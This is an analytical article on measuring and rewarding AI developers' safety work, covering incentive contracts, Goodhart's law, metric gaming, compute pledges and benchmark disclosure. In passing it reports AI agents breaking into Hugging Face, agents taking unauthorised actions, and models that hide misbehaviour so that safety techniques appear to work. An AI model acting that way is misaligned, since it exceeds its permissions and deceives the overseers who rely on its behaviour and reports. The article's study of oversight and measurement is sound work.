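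Some of these measures use counterfactual reasoning, but they apply it to the danger of a model rather than the benefit of safety work. SB 53 excludes the risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. The Index has an indicator for human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm. These trials compare people who have the system with people who don't, so they have the same Y₁ − Y₀ structure as an impact evaluation. They can show a company how dangerous its model is, but not whether its safety programme has reduced that danger. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies ran such a trial on the flagship model that the institute assessed.

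Courts can make companies pay for harm more directly. The Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google over claims that their chatbots encouraged people who later killed themselves. A wrongful-death case generally depends on whether the defendant's conduct caused the death, so the court has to consider what would have happened without that conduct. But courts do this for one death at a time, usually years later.

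### Government purchasing as regulation

A government can also influence developers by refusing to buy from companies that don't meet its conditions. This can work faster than legislation, and it can affect people who never deal with the government, because a developer may find it easier to change a model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Each contract must require the supplier to pay for removing the model if the agency ends the contract over the supplier's noncompliance. This ties money to how a model behaves, but political neutrality is a different goal from preventing harm.

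Critics of regulation by purchasing object that officials and suppliers can set important rules in private, without a vote or public consultation. The rules bind only companies that want the government's business, and the next administration can change them. A federal purchasing officer could also, in principle, override part of a state safety law, because SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer.

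A government buyer may also want fewer safeguards. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon used its purchasing power to press Anthropic to drop its safety limits. This seems the most serious of the objections, since the others could apply to any government purchasing. Better drafting wouldn't solve it, because the buyer itself wants fewer safeguards.

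No publicly known contract pays an AI developer according to a safety measure, though one may exist, since many company contracts are confidential. In the closest arrangements, the developer is the one paying. Bug bounties pay outsiders for each flaw they find, and some developers also pay outside experts to test their models. Developers can face fines, but mostly for missing documents, late reports and broken procedures.

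A funder writing the first such contract couldn't get the data from existing reports. None of the documents that the two state laws require includes the rate of unauthorised actions per million sessions, and the accord doesn't oblige companies to publish anything. The contract would have to define unauthorised actions, specify who counts them, and give the funder access to the developer's logs.

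## Why measures tied to rewards get gamed

If a developer's pay depends on how few unauthorised actions its agents take, the developer can earn more by making the agents safer or by changing what gets counted. An economist and a psychologist each described this problem in the 1970s.

The economist Charles Goodhart was thinking of central banks, many of which tried to control inflation in the early 1970s by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to measure that amount, and each country tended to choose the measure with the most stable relationship to national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between these measures and national income had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures chosen as targets.

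At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a reliable statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his conference paper on British monetary policy as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

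Goodhart argues that people change their behaviour once they have a reason to meet the target. He adds that the authorities who set a target also want to show success, so they may ignore manipulation they see. A funder who has publicly announced a safety programme has a similar incentive, because a good number makes both the funder and the developer look competent.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was discussing examination results, according to *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers. Taken literally, this wording is too strong, because a measure can lose much of its accuracy when rewards depend on it and still be worth using to set rewards.

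Campbell's law, named after Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more subject it becomes to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. So the number gets less accurate and the work gets worse. In Texarkana, for example, companies paid according to pupils' test gains taught them the answers to questions on the final test, which made the scores meaningless and wasted lesson time. An AI developer paid per completed test could similarly fill its schedule with easy tests, leaving its staff less time to look for real problems.

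*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general pattern as using a helpful metric so heavily that further optimisation achieves nothing or does harm. This suggests there is a right amount of pressure to put on a measure, and economists have a model for working out how much.

### How strong should the bonus be?

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a buyer who pays someone to do several tasks but can measure some better than others. George Baker developed a related model in 1992. The model here combines Holmstrom and Milgrom's treatment of risk with the simple effort costs from Thiele's *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (2007).

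Suppose the developer can put effort into two things. One is real safety work, and the other is presentation, which means anything that improves the score without making agents safer, such as choosing tests that they already pass. Call the two amounts of effort a₁ and a₂, or a for the pair. Then

value to the funder = f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

measure = g·a + noise

pay = s + b × measure

cost of effort = |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂²)/2

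Here f lists what each kind of effort is worth to the funder, and g lists how much each kind raises the score. The noise has mean zero and variance σ². The fixed fee is s, and the bonus for each point of the score is b. The squares in the cost mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before.

One more unit of safety work earns the developer a bonus of bg₁ and costs it a₁, so it stops when a₁ = bg₁. Likewise, a₂ = bg₂. The developer therefore divides its effort according to g, regardless of f, which is what the funder values.

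Noise makes pay uncertain, and the developer dislikes uncertainty. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumptions, uncertain pay is worth its average minus rb²σ²/2, where r is the developer's risk aversion. The joint surplus, meaning the total gain to the two sides, is the value of the work minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk. The payments themselves cancel out because they only move money between the two. Substituting a = bg gives

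surplus = b(f·g) − b²(|g|² + rσ²)/2

Raising b slightly adds f·g to the surplus and subtracts b(|g|² + rσ²). The best bonus is the one at which these are equal:

b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

The bonus should be larger when the score responds to useful work, and smaller when the score also responds to useless work, when the score is noisy, or when the developer is very risk-averse.

If the funder could observe effort and pay for it directly, it would ask for a = f, and the surplus would be |f|²/2. That is the best possible result. The share of it that a bonus contract can secure is

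share = cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

where θ is the angle between f and g. The cosine term is the loss from distortion, the gap between the actions that the measure rewards and the actions that serve the real goal. The other term is the loss from noise. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, likewise characterises performance measures by these two properties, and Thiele credits Baker with using the angle to describe distortion.

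### A quiet output measure against a noisy outcome measure

Let f = (1, 0), so safety work is worth $1 million per unit to the funder and presentation is worth nothing. The best possible result is one unit of safety work, which costs $500,000 and leaves a surplus of $500,000.

The funder could base payment on the number of completed tests. This output measure has little noise (rσ² = 0.1), but presentation raises it as much as safety work does, so g = (1, 1). The funder could instead base payment on the rate of unauthorised actions in real use, with a lower rate earning more points. Presentation barely affects this outcome measure, so g = (1, 0.2), but customers and attackers affect it a lot, so rσ² = 3. The numbers in this example are invented.

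| | Output measure | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|
| Best bonus rate, b | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Units of real safety work | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Units of presentation | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Value to the funder | $476,000 | $248,000 |
| Cost of effort | $227,000 | $32,000 |
| Cost of risk | $11,000 | $92,000 |
| Surplus | $238,000 | $124,000 |
| Share of the best possible surplus | 48% | 25% |

A measure that is harder to game can still be the worse one to pay on. The output measure is much easier to game. Half of the effort it encourages is wasted, and the score rises by twice as much as the value of the work. Yet paying on it yields nearly twice the surplus, because the funder can attach a decent bonus to it without exposing the developer to much risk.

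More data would change this. Without noise, the outcome measure would secure 96 percent of the best possible surplus, compared with only 50 percent for the output measure. The outcome measure becomes the better choice once rσ² falls below 1.06. To reach that point, the funder would need a little under three times as many sessions, if all the noise came from chance and fell in inverse proportion to the number of sessions. But the effect of a wave of attacks that hits every session at once would not average out, however many sessions there were.

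The result also depends on the developer being averse to risk, and a large company may not mind a $1 million gamble. Holmstrom and Milgrom answer a similar objection by noting that imperfect measurement can produce comparable costs even when nobody is averse to risk. In Thiele's own model, the developer is indifferent to risk, but the funder can never make it pay money back. The best bonus is then f·g / (2|g|²), which doesn't contain σ². With the same f and g, the funder's profit would be 25 percent of the best possible surplus under the output measure and 48 percent under the outcome measure, so the ranking reverses.

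The evidence is also mixed on whether bonuses are smaller in jobs where results are less predictable, as the model predicts. Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) questions this prediction, and studies of executive pay, sharecropping and franchising have sometimes found the opposite. One possible reason is that a buyer in an unpredictable business doesn't know which tasks to ask for, so it has more to gain from paying for results. A funder of AI safety work could easily be in that position.

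A funder can lose money by making the bonus too large. Suppose it pays the full $1 million for each point of the output measure. The developer does the ideal amount of safety work, but also an equal amount of presentation. The safety work is worth $1 million, but the combined effort costs $1 million and the risk costs another $50,000, so the two sides together would be better off with no contract.

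### When a fixed fee is better

In the model above, presentation wastes effort but doesn't make safety work any harder. That is often unrealistic, because the same few specialists may have to do both. Holmstrom and Milgrom also study the case in which the burden of work depends on the total attention a person gives to all tasks, so that more time on one leaves less for the others.

Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication. If nobody can measure those other skills, the only way to encourage teachers to work on them is to reduce the bonus for test scores.

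Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus can be zero. In their example, a customer can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without any attention to detail. The builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee. Any bonus for punctuality makes the builder put all their effort into finishing on time, so a fixed fee is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

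For an AI developer, the equivalent of attention to detail might be searching for dangerous behaviour that no existing test covers. A funder can count completed tests but has almost no way to count failures that nobody has imagined yet. If the same engineers run the tests and do the searching, paying per test could lead them to stop searching altogether.

Some evidence suggests that people do divide their attention in this way. Thiele describes a business school at the University of Rochester that changed how it evaluated and rewarded its staff in the early 1990s. Teaching improved significantly, but research output fell. This is only one school, but the result matches what the model predicts when the same people do both tasks.

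*Why Strong Rewards in Government and Nonprofit Programs Don't Work* (Weisbrod, 2025) uses US federal judges to argue that weak rewards can be efficient. Congress pays all judges at the same level of court the same salary, however well they perform, and they hold their posts for life. A bonus for the number of cases decided would be easy to administer, but nobody has a good measure of justice to use alongside it.

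Weisbrod goes further and argues that it is inefficient to do "the best we can" by rewarding what is easy to measure and ignoring the rest. That seems too strong as a general rule, because in the two-task example a modest bonus on a badly distorted measure was still much better than no bonus. The warning is right when the rewarded work takes time away from something essential, so the funder needs to know how the developer staffs its safety teams before choosing a bonus.

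Separating the tasks can help. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. A developer could pay one team for each standard test it runs and pay another team fixed salaries to look for new kinds of failure. This works only if the developer can't quietly move people from the second team to the first.

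Another remedy is to make the people being paid share in the losses caused by what they neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus. They explain that franchisees who run down the business to raise this month's sales lose some of the business's long-term value, whereas managers don't. By the same reasoning, paying a developer per test is less dangerous if the developer is also liable for the harm its agents cause.

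### Distortion, noise and falsification

A score can mislead a funder even when nobody has cheated, because some changes in it are noise, which the developer can't exploit. For example, if customers happen to give agents riskier tasks one month, the rate of unauthorised actions will rise through no fault of the developer.

Distortion results from the developer's choices. Thiele recounts that AT&T once rewarded its software engineers for the number of lines of code they wrote, and their programs turned out longer than necessary. An auditor would still have found the line count accurate. Likewise, a developer that runs 2,000 easy tests can accurately report that it ran 2,000 tests.

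Falsification means reporting a number that the agreed method of measurement would not have produced. A developer might delete incidents from its logs, much as the police patrols in Weisbrod's example under-reported their stops of minority drivers. Whether an omission is falsification or distortion depends on the rules. If a contract lets the developer exclude incidents caused by unclear instructions, interpreting "unclear" generously is distortion, but without that exception, leaving those incidents out is falsification.

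The model represents distortion by the angle between f and g, and noise by σ². It leaves out falsification, because the funder always receives the true measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their general framework can include manipulating accounting figures as another activity the buyer doesn't want. They also show that when manipulation uses up resources, the best bonus can be the same as it is with noise.

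An outcome measure that is hard to raise through presentation may still be easy to falsify. Suppose the developer in the outcome contract can also put effort into hiding incidents, and each unit of this effort raises the score twice as much as a unit of safety work. Then g = (1, 0.2, 2), and the share of the best possible surplus falls from 25 percent to 12 percent.

Even this addition treats hiding an incident as ordinary work, limited only by the effort it takes, and deleting a line from a log takes almost none. Most companies are deterred by conscience, the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty, but the formula includes none of these. A funder can reduce distortion by choosing a better measure or a smaller bonus, but it also needs inspections, penalties and its own access to the logs to guard against falsification.

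### Making an audit score harder to game

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines one kind of distortion on online platforms, whose recommendation software chooses which posts and videos people see. Regulators enforcing the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act increasingly accept safety scores as evidence of compliance, which gives platforms a reason to improve their scores by any available means.

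In their set-up, an auditor uses software to rate each item from 0 to 1 for how harmful it appears. A platform passes if the average rating of what people see is no higher than a published limit. But the same harmful post can exist in several versions, with different wording, captions or thumbnails, and the software may rate some of them much lower than others. A platform can pass by showing people the low-rated versions, without reducing the amount of harmful material they see.

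Burnat and Davidson call a metric "manipulation invariant" if a platform can't change its score by swapping one version of an item for an equivalent one. The auditor groups together all versions with the same meaning. If two ways of running the platform give each group the same share of views, the metric must score them the same. A metric that rates each version separately fails this test if two versions in a group get different ratings.

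Burnat and Davidson's repair gives every version in a group of equivalent versions the worst rating that any of them receives. If one wording of a threat is rated 0.95 and another 0.15, both count as 0.95. Averaging the ratings would also give equivalent versions the same rating, but it could lower the score the software had given an item. Burnat and Davidson prove that using the worst rating is the smallest change that rates equivalent versions the same and never lowers a rating.

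They test this on an invented catalogue with four harmless items and three harmful ones. Each harmful item has an original version, rated between 0.85 and 0.95, and a manipulated version, rated between 0.10 and 0.15. The limit for passing is 0.20.

With worst-version scoring, every harmful item counts for at least 0.85. If half of what people saw was harmful, the average would be at least 0.425, which is over the 0.20 limit, and the platform would fail. A platform that passes can't have a harmful share above 0.20/0.85, or about 0.235. With separate ratings, a harmful item may count for as little as 0.10, so the same calculation gives a maximum share of 0.20/0.10, or 2.0. That rules nothing out, since a share can't exceed 1.

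| Scoring rule | Lowest score of a harmful item | Upper bound on the harmful share | Harmful share that suits the platform best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version separately | 0.10 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Average of equivalent versions | 0.475 | 0.421 | 14.6% |
| Worst equivalent version | 0.85 | 0.235 | 7.4% |

The last column assumes the platform chooses the mix most useful to it, for example because it keeps people watching. Under separate ratings, the platform shows only harmful material and still passes. Burnat and Davidson repeated the comparison on 500 randomly generated catalogues. The harmful share averaged 100 percent with separate ratings and 11.6 percent with worst-version scoring, and the gap was more than 76 percentage points every time. This consistency isn't surprising, because every catalogue included low-rated versions of harmful items that were slightly more useful to the platform.

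A funder could adapt the idea to AI agents by grouping test tasks that differ only in wording. An agent that deleted the wrong files under any wording would fail the whole group, so the developer would gain nothing by choosing the easiest one. If this halved the effect of presentation on the output measure in the earlier example, so that g = (1, 0.5), the contract would secure 74 percent of the best possible surplus instead of 48 percent. A developer that chose the groups itself could still pick tasks that its agents handled well in every wording.

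Burnat and Davidson present their method as a way to harden one part of an audit, not as a complete solution. All their numerical tests use synthetic ratings, including one with groups from a public collection of hate-speech examples, and they have not tried the method on a working platform. They also do not cover sampling errors, attacks on the rating software, or new versions of an item that fall outside the published rules.

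The bound is also useful only if the rating software recognises at least one version of every harmful item. If one harmful group contained only versions rated 0.05 or lower, the bound would be 0.20/0.05, or 4, which is useless. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such a group separately as uncertified, so that it doesn't affect the bound for the rest.

The basic proof also assumes that all items in a group are equally harmful and that the auditor has labelled them correctly. Burnat and Davidson allow for mistakes by adding an error term to the bound. In one worked example, where harmful items count for at least 0.90, allowing up to an 18 percent chance of a wrong label for each version raises the bound on the expected harmful share from 0.222 to 0.402. The calculation needs a limit on the error rate for each version, not just an average, because a platform could show people mainly the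 few items that the auditor had mislabelled.

Stricter grouping reduces the risk of mixing harmless material with harmful material, but it can weaken the guarantee. In a small example, Burnat and Davidson raised the standard for treating two versions as equivalent, and one harmful pair split. Its low-rated version then stood alone, and the lowest score of a harmful item fell from 0.85 to 0.10. Platforms therefore have a reason to lobby over how the auditor draws the groups, and the proof takes the published groups as given.

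Burnat and Davidson also assume that the auditor can get the data it asks for. Worst-version scoring can't correct for harmful items that a platform leaves out of that data, or for incidents that a developer deletes from its logs.

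## Measuring inputs: money, staff and computing power

The simplest input measure is an absolute sum of money. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that its Alignment Project has £27 million for research on alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. An auditor could check these amounts against bank transfers. But the amount alone doesn't show whether £5.6 million is a lot for OpenAI, so a share of each company's spending is more useful for comparing companies of different sizes.

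Safety's share of a developer's resources can vary greatly depending on the denominator. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on research, including $5 million on safety, and has $500 million in annual revenue. Safety is then 5 percent of research spending but only 1 percent of revenue. If the safety team mostly reads records of what agents did, it might use less than 1 percent of the company's computing power. Safety's share of revenue also falls when sales rise and the safety budget stays the same, and its share of computing power leaves out staff time.

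Deciding what counts as safety work is harder. Testing agents for unauthorised actions clearly counts, but a lot of work serves both safety and product development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes experiments in training its Astra models between 20 July and 6 August 2026, just after the company tightened security in its research systems. Most of the computing power in those experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. An accountant could class the runs as safety work because of their purpose, or as ordinary development because Astra was about to become a product.

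AI developers keep nearly all the records of these inputs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that personnel departments already have staff counts by role, and that AI companies probably track computing power carefully to manage costs. The totals should therefore be fairly reliable. The figures for safety are less reliable, because the company's own staff usually decide which teams and computing jobs count as safety.

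### Relabelling

Suppose the same developer also spends $10 million a year on reliability, which means stopping its agents from crashing, misreading files or losing track of a task. One year it decides that reliability is part of safety.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | $5 million | $15 million |
| Reliability, listed separately | $10 million | $0 |
| Other research | $85 million | $85 million |
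| All research | $100 million | $100 million |
| Safety share | 5% | 15% |

The reported safety share has tripled from 5 to 15 percent because reliability work now counts as safety, but nobody has joined the safety team or run an extra test. The new label isn't necessarily dishonest, since reliability work can prevent unauthorised actions, such as an agent deleting the wrong file after misreading its name. Either definition is defensible, but last year's figure under the narrow definition shouldn't be compared with this year's under the broad one. Under the broad definition, the share was 15 percent in both years.

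The best evidence on relabelling comes from company tax. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a programme that cut a company's tax rate if it met several conditions, including spending a minimum share of revenue on research and development (R&D). Before 2008 the minimum was 5 percent, and reaching it could lower the rate from 33 percent to 15 percent. The government then changed the minimum to 3, 4 or 6 percent, depending on the company's size.

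Many companies reported R&D just above the minimum. Chinese accounts list R&D as part of administrative expenses, and the rest of that category dropped sharply at the same thresholds, which suggests that companies had relabelled ordinary overheads as R&D. Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported R&D. The programme also increased real R&D.

Relabelling would probably be easier in AI safety. The Chinese companies had to pass a special audit, and the tax authority held records of their invoices, whereas safety spending has no standard accounting definition. But AI developers currently have much less to gain from relabelling, since reporting a high safety share doesn't lower their taxes.

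Chen and colleagues could detect the relabelling because they saw the categories that shrank as well as the one that grew. A funder should likewise ask for the whole research budget, broken down the same way each year. In the invented example, the $10 million missing from reliability work would reveal the change.

### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this effort, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

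OpenAI's pledge covered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's computing power. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a pledge, doubles its total every year, and gives alignment 5 units a year. Alignment's share falls from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth. The company has still kept its promise, because it has given alignment 20 units, a fifth of the original 100.

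The pledge had no timetable either. A source told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*) that the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little until the fourth year. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

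Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. It later told US senators that it was still upholding the pledge, and that the pledge had always covered safety efforts across the company. In the original announcement, OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports this broader reading. But it also described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, so counting that existing work towards the 20 percent would be relabelling.

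The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge as worded. The pledge specified a percentage but left OpenAI to set the timetable and check its own compliance. To verify that compliance, outsiders would need to know how much computing power the company had secured by July 2023 and how much it had since used for alignment.

### The 2026 monitoring overhead

OpenAI expanded its safety monitoring after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors (running a model to produce answers or actions), though the overhead varies substantially between workloads. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports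 that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for it.

The denominator is again easy to mistake. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* correctly gives the overhead relative to the monitored workloads, but then wrongly describes it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power, 25 of them for inference that it monitors. A 20 percent overhead adds 5 units, which is less than 5 percent of the new total of 105. Even if the company monitored all 100 units, the monitoring would take 20 units out of 120, or a sixth.

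The figure shows that OpenAI is willing to devote a noticeable amount of scarce computing power to monitoring its riskiest work, which is more than a written policy would show. But it is the company's own estimate, and OpenAI has not said what share of its total computing power the monitoring uses. The figure also doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the monitoring catches, since a wasteful system and a thorough one could have the same overhead.

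The figure also does not show that OpenAI fulfilled its 2023 pledge, which was for research on an unsolved problem. Monitoring might count under the broader reading OpenAI gave the senators, but that reading would make the pledge much easier to meet.

The overhead also leaves out the cost of delays. OpenAI stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that type on hold. These delays may have cost the company more than the monitoring did, but that cost wouldn't appear in a safety budget.

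Computing power that a company withholds from risky work doesn't automatically go to safety. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models further after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that over the following week, in the training work it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent and that allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the fall. Together, these percentages imply that the total shrank by only about 2 percent.

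### When AI does the research

Headcounts and budgets are harder to interpret when AI systems do part of the work. Twenty safety researchers who each direct a dozen agents are a different resource from twenty who work alone. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. Several cover inputs, but they are mainly meant to detect automation, not to grade a company's commitment to safety.

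One input metric is the number and seniority of researchers, broken down by team. Chan and colleagues exclude from the count people who build products on top of existing models, as well as business and legal staff. A fall in headcount could mean that AI is replacing researchers, and it could also leave fewer people to check the AI's work. But companies also cut staff when money is short. Researchers may also become more valuable before full automation, because agents still need people to direct them, so a steady headcount doesn't prove that little has changed.

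Another input metric is the distribution of computing power among activities such as training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI and service to customers. A shift towards internal use, especially relative to customer use, suggests more automation. None of these categories is specific to safety, so a funder who wanted to know safety's share would have to divide each one further. Companies consider this information highly sensitive, and in 2024 many stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for the main stage of training. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the data confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

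The third, capital share, is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing:

capital share = (computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

A developer that spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on staff and everything else has a capital share of 60 percent. As AI takes over work from people, the share should rise. But it would also rise if chips became more expensive. If the same computing cost $90 million, the share would be 90/130, or 69 percent, with no more automation. The metric is easy to calculate from existing accounts, but users need to know why it changed before acting on it.

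The most useful proposal for safety is to compare how quickly AI is automating safety research and capabilities research (work on making models more capable). Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure. For example, a failed safety technique can look successful if the model hides its misbehaviour.

Suppose 10 of a company's 100 researchers work on safety, and AI tools make them 1.5 times as productive and the other 90 three times as productive. The safety team now does the work of 15 people and the rest do the work of 270, so safety's share of the total work has fallen from 10 percent to about 5 percent, even though its share of headcount is still 10 percent.

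This comparison measures how productive the inputs are, so a company can't calculate it from payroll records. Chan and colleagues recommend starting with tests of AI on both kinds of research task and with staff surveys about how much time AI saves. Surveys are easy to run, but people can misjudge their own productivity. Controlled experiments comparing people, AI systems and teams of both would be more objective but take far more effort.

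In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on its research organisation's use of AI, but did not separate safety from capabilities. By mid-August the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent running) for each human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI services a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into phases, such as designing, building and analysing.

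That separation matters because many safety experts fear that alignment won't keep up as AI speeds up other research, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI also says that it cannot assume safety will keep pace. It says that measures such as the amount of code written are easy to gather but hard to interpret. The same is true of agent-workdays.

### The case for and against inputs

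Inputs can be measured before anything goes wrong. A regulator can require a developer to assign staff and chips to a safety team before it trains a model, and can check a month later whether it did. IFP, a US think tank, proposes a rule of this kind for automated AI research. If the research passed a set danger threshold, policymakers would give companies incentives to move computing power and talent elsewhere, for example into making the automation safer.

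Developers control their inputs almost completely, so they also wouldn't demand much extra pay for taking on risk. Checking inputs takes little work because payroll records, invoices and computing logs already exist. But Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders may struggle to verify figures that companies collect about themselves, and recommend that independent organisations corroborate these figures or run the staff surveys.

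The main objection to input metrics is that spending doesn't prove any effect. A developer can fill a safety team with people who have no authority to delay a release, or give it computing power for experiments that produce no useful findings. Low inputs are more informative than high ones, because a team without enough chips can't run large experiments, however good its ideas are, while a team with plenty may still discover nothing. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of computing power kept Superalignment from carrying out its more ambitious plans.

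Paying for inputs also rewards spending for its own sake, as cost-plus contracts do, and penalises efficiency. If engineers found a way to catch the same misbehaviour with half the computing power, a monitoring overhead of 20 percent would fall to 10 percent. A funder who paid in proportion to the overhead would then halve the developer's payment.

A minimum is less harmful than a sliding scale here, because a developer gains nothing by spending beyond it. Simulations by Chen and colleagues also suggest that when relabelling is easy, a threshold can encourage more real research for the same public money than a tax credit for every unit of spending. With a threshold, inspectors can concentrate on the few companies that claim the reward. That advantage would be smaller in AI, because there are few enough leading developers to inspect them all.

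A funder could also ask how often a safety team requested staff or computing power and how often managers refused. At OpenAI, where researchers could request extra chips between quarterly budgets, a funder reading a log of refusals would have seen Superalignment's shortage within months. An efficient team would not score worse for needing less. Managers could still discourage staff from asking, so the funder would also need to speak to the team.

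## Measuring outputs: safety tests and published reports

A safety team uses staff and computing power to produce documents and test results. The main documents are safety frameworks, such as those SB 53 requires, and system cards, which report how a new model behaved in testing. Outsiders can count these documents, grade them, or compare the test results in them.

### What a test score stands for

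A completed test is an output, and its score can be both an output and a proxy, which is an early, measurable quantity used in place of one that comes later or is harder to measure. Suppose the developer in the invented example gives an agent 1,000 test tasks, and the agent takes unauthorised actions in 20 of them. The 2 percent score is an output because the safety team chose the tasks and produced the score. But the funder uses it as a proxy, caring about it only because it may predict what agents will later do to customers' files.

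A benchmark score can be accurate and still be a poor proxy of safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which designers first turn an abstract idea such as toxicity into a set of prompts and then reduce the model's answers to a number. Halving a toxicity score therefore doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users.

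One thing that gets lost is how often a situation comes up in real use. Yu and colleagues suggest putting it back with a simple formula:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

One estimate uses Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, which refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful or toxic ones. The failure rate was about twice as high for hateful requests, which were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real chatbot conversations. In a million real requests, the model would therefore answer roughly 11 harmful requests about self-harm and 69 hateful ones, a sixfold difference. The estimate assumes that models refuse real requests as often as test requests, which is not at all certain.

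Potential harm also depends on how many people use a product. Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. Yet the estimated potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as high, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These are rough estimates of exposure, not counts of teenagers harmed.

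### Counting disclosures

Counting safety documents is the crudest way to measure them. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, published a count for nine leading Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. It covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model. Only nine, or 1.1 percent, had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813, and the remaining 13 presumably had something too vague to count.

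A disclosure counted only if it contained a specific finding about something like harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities, not just a general claim that the company had trained the model to be safe. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis also didn't count a main model's result for the model's other sizes and versions.

That rule is sensible because a smaller version can behave differently, but it makes the share depend on how a company packages its models. A company that releases a model in ten sizes and publishes results only for the largest scores 10 percent, while one that releases only the largest size scores 100 percent for the same testing. SemiAnalysis warns against using the shares to rank companies' safety because companies name sizes and versions differently. The 857 models also include 116 research models, for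 which a missing safety report matters less than for a product.

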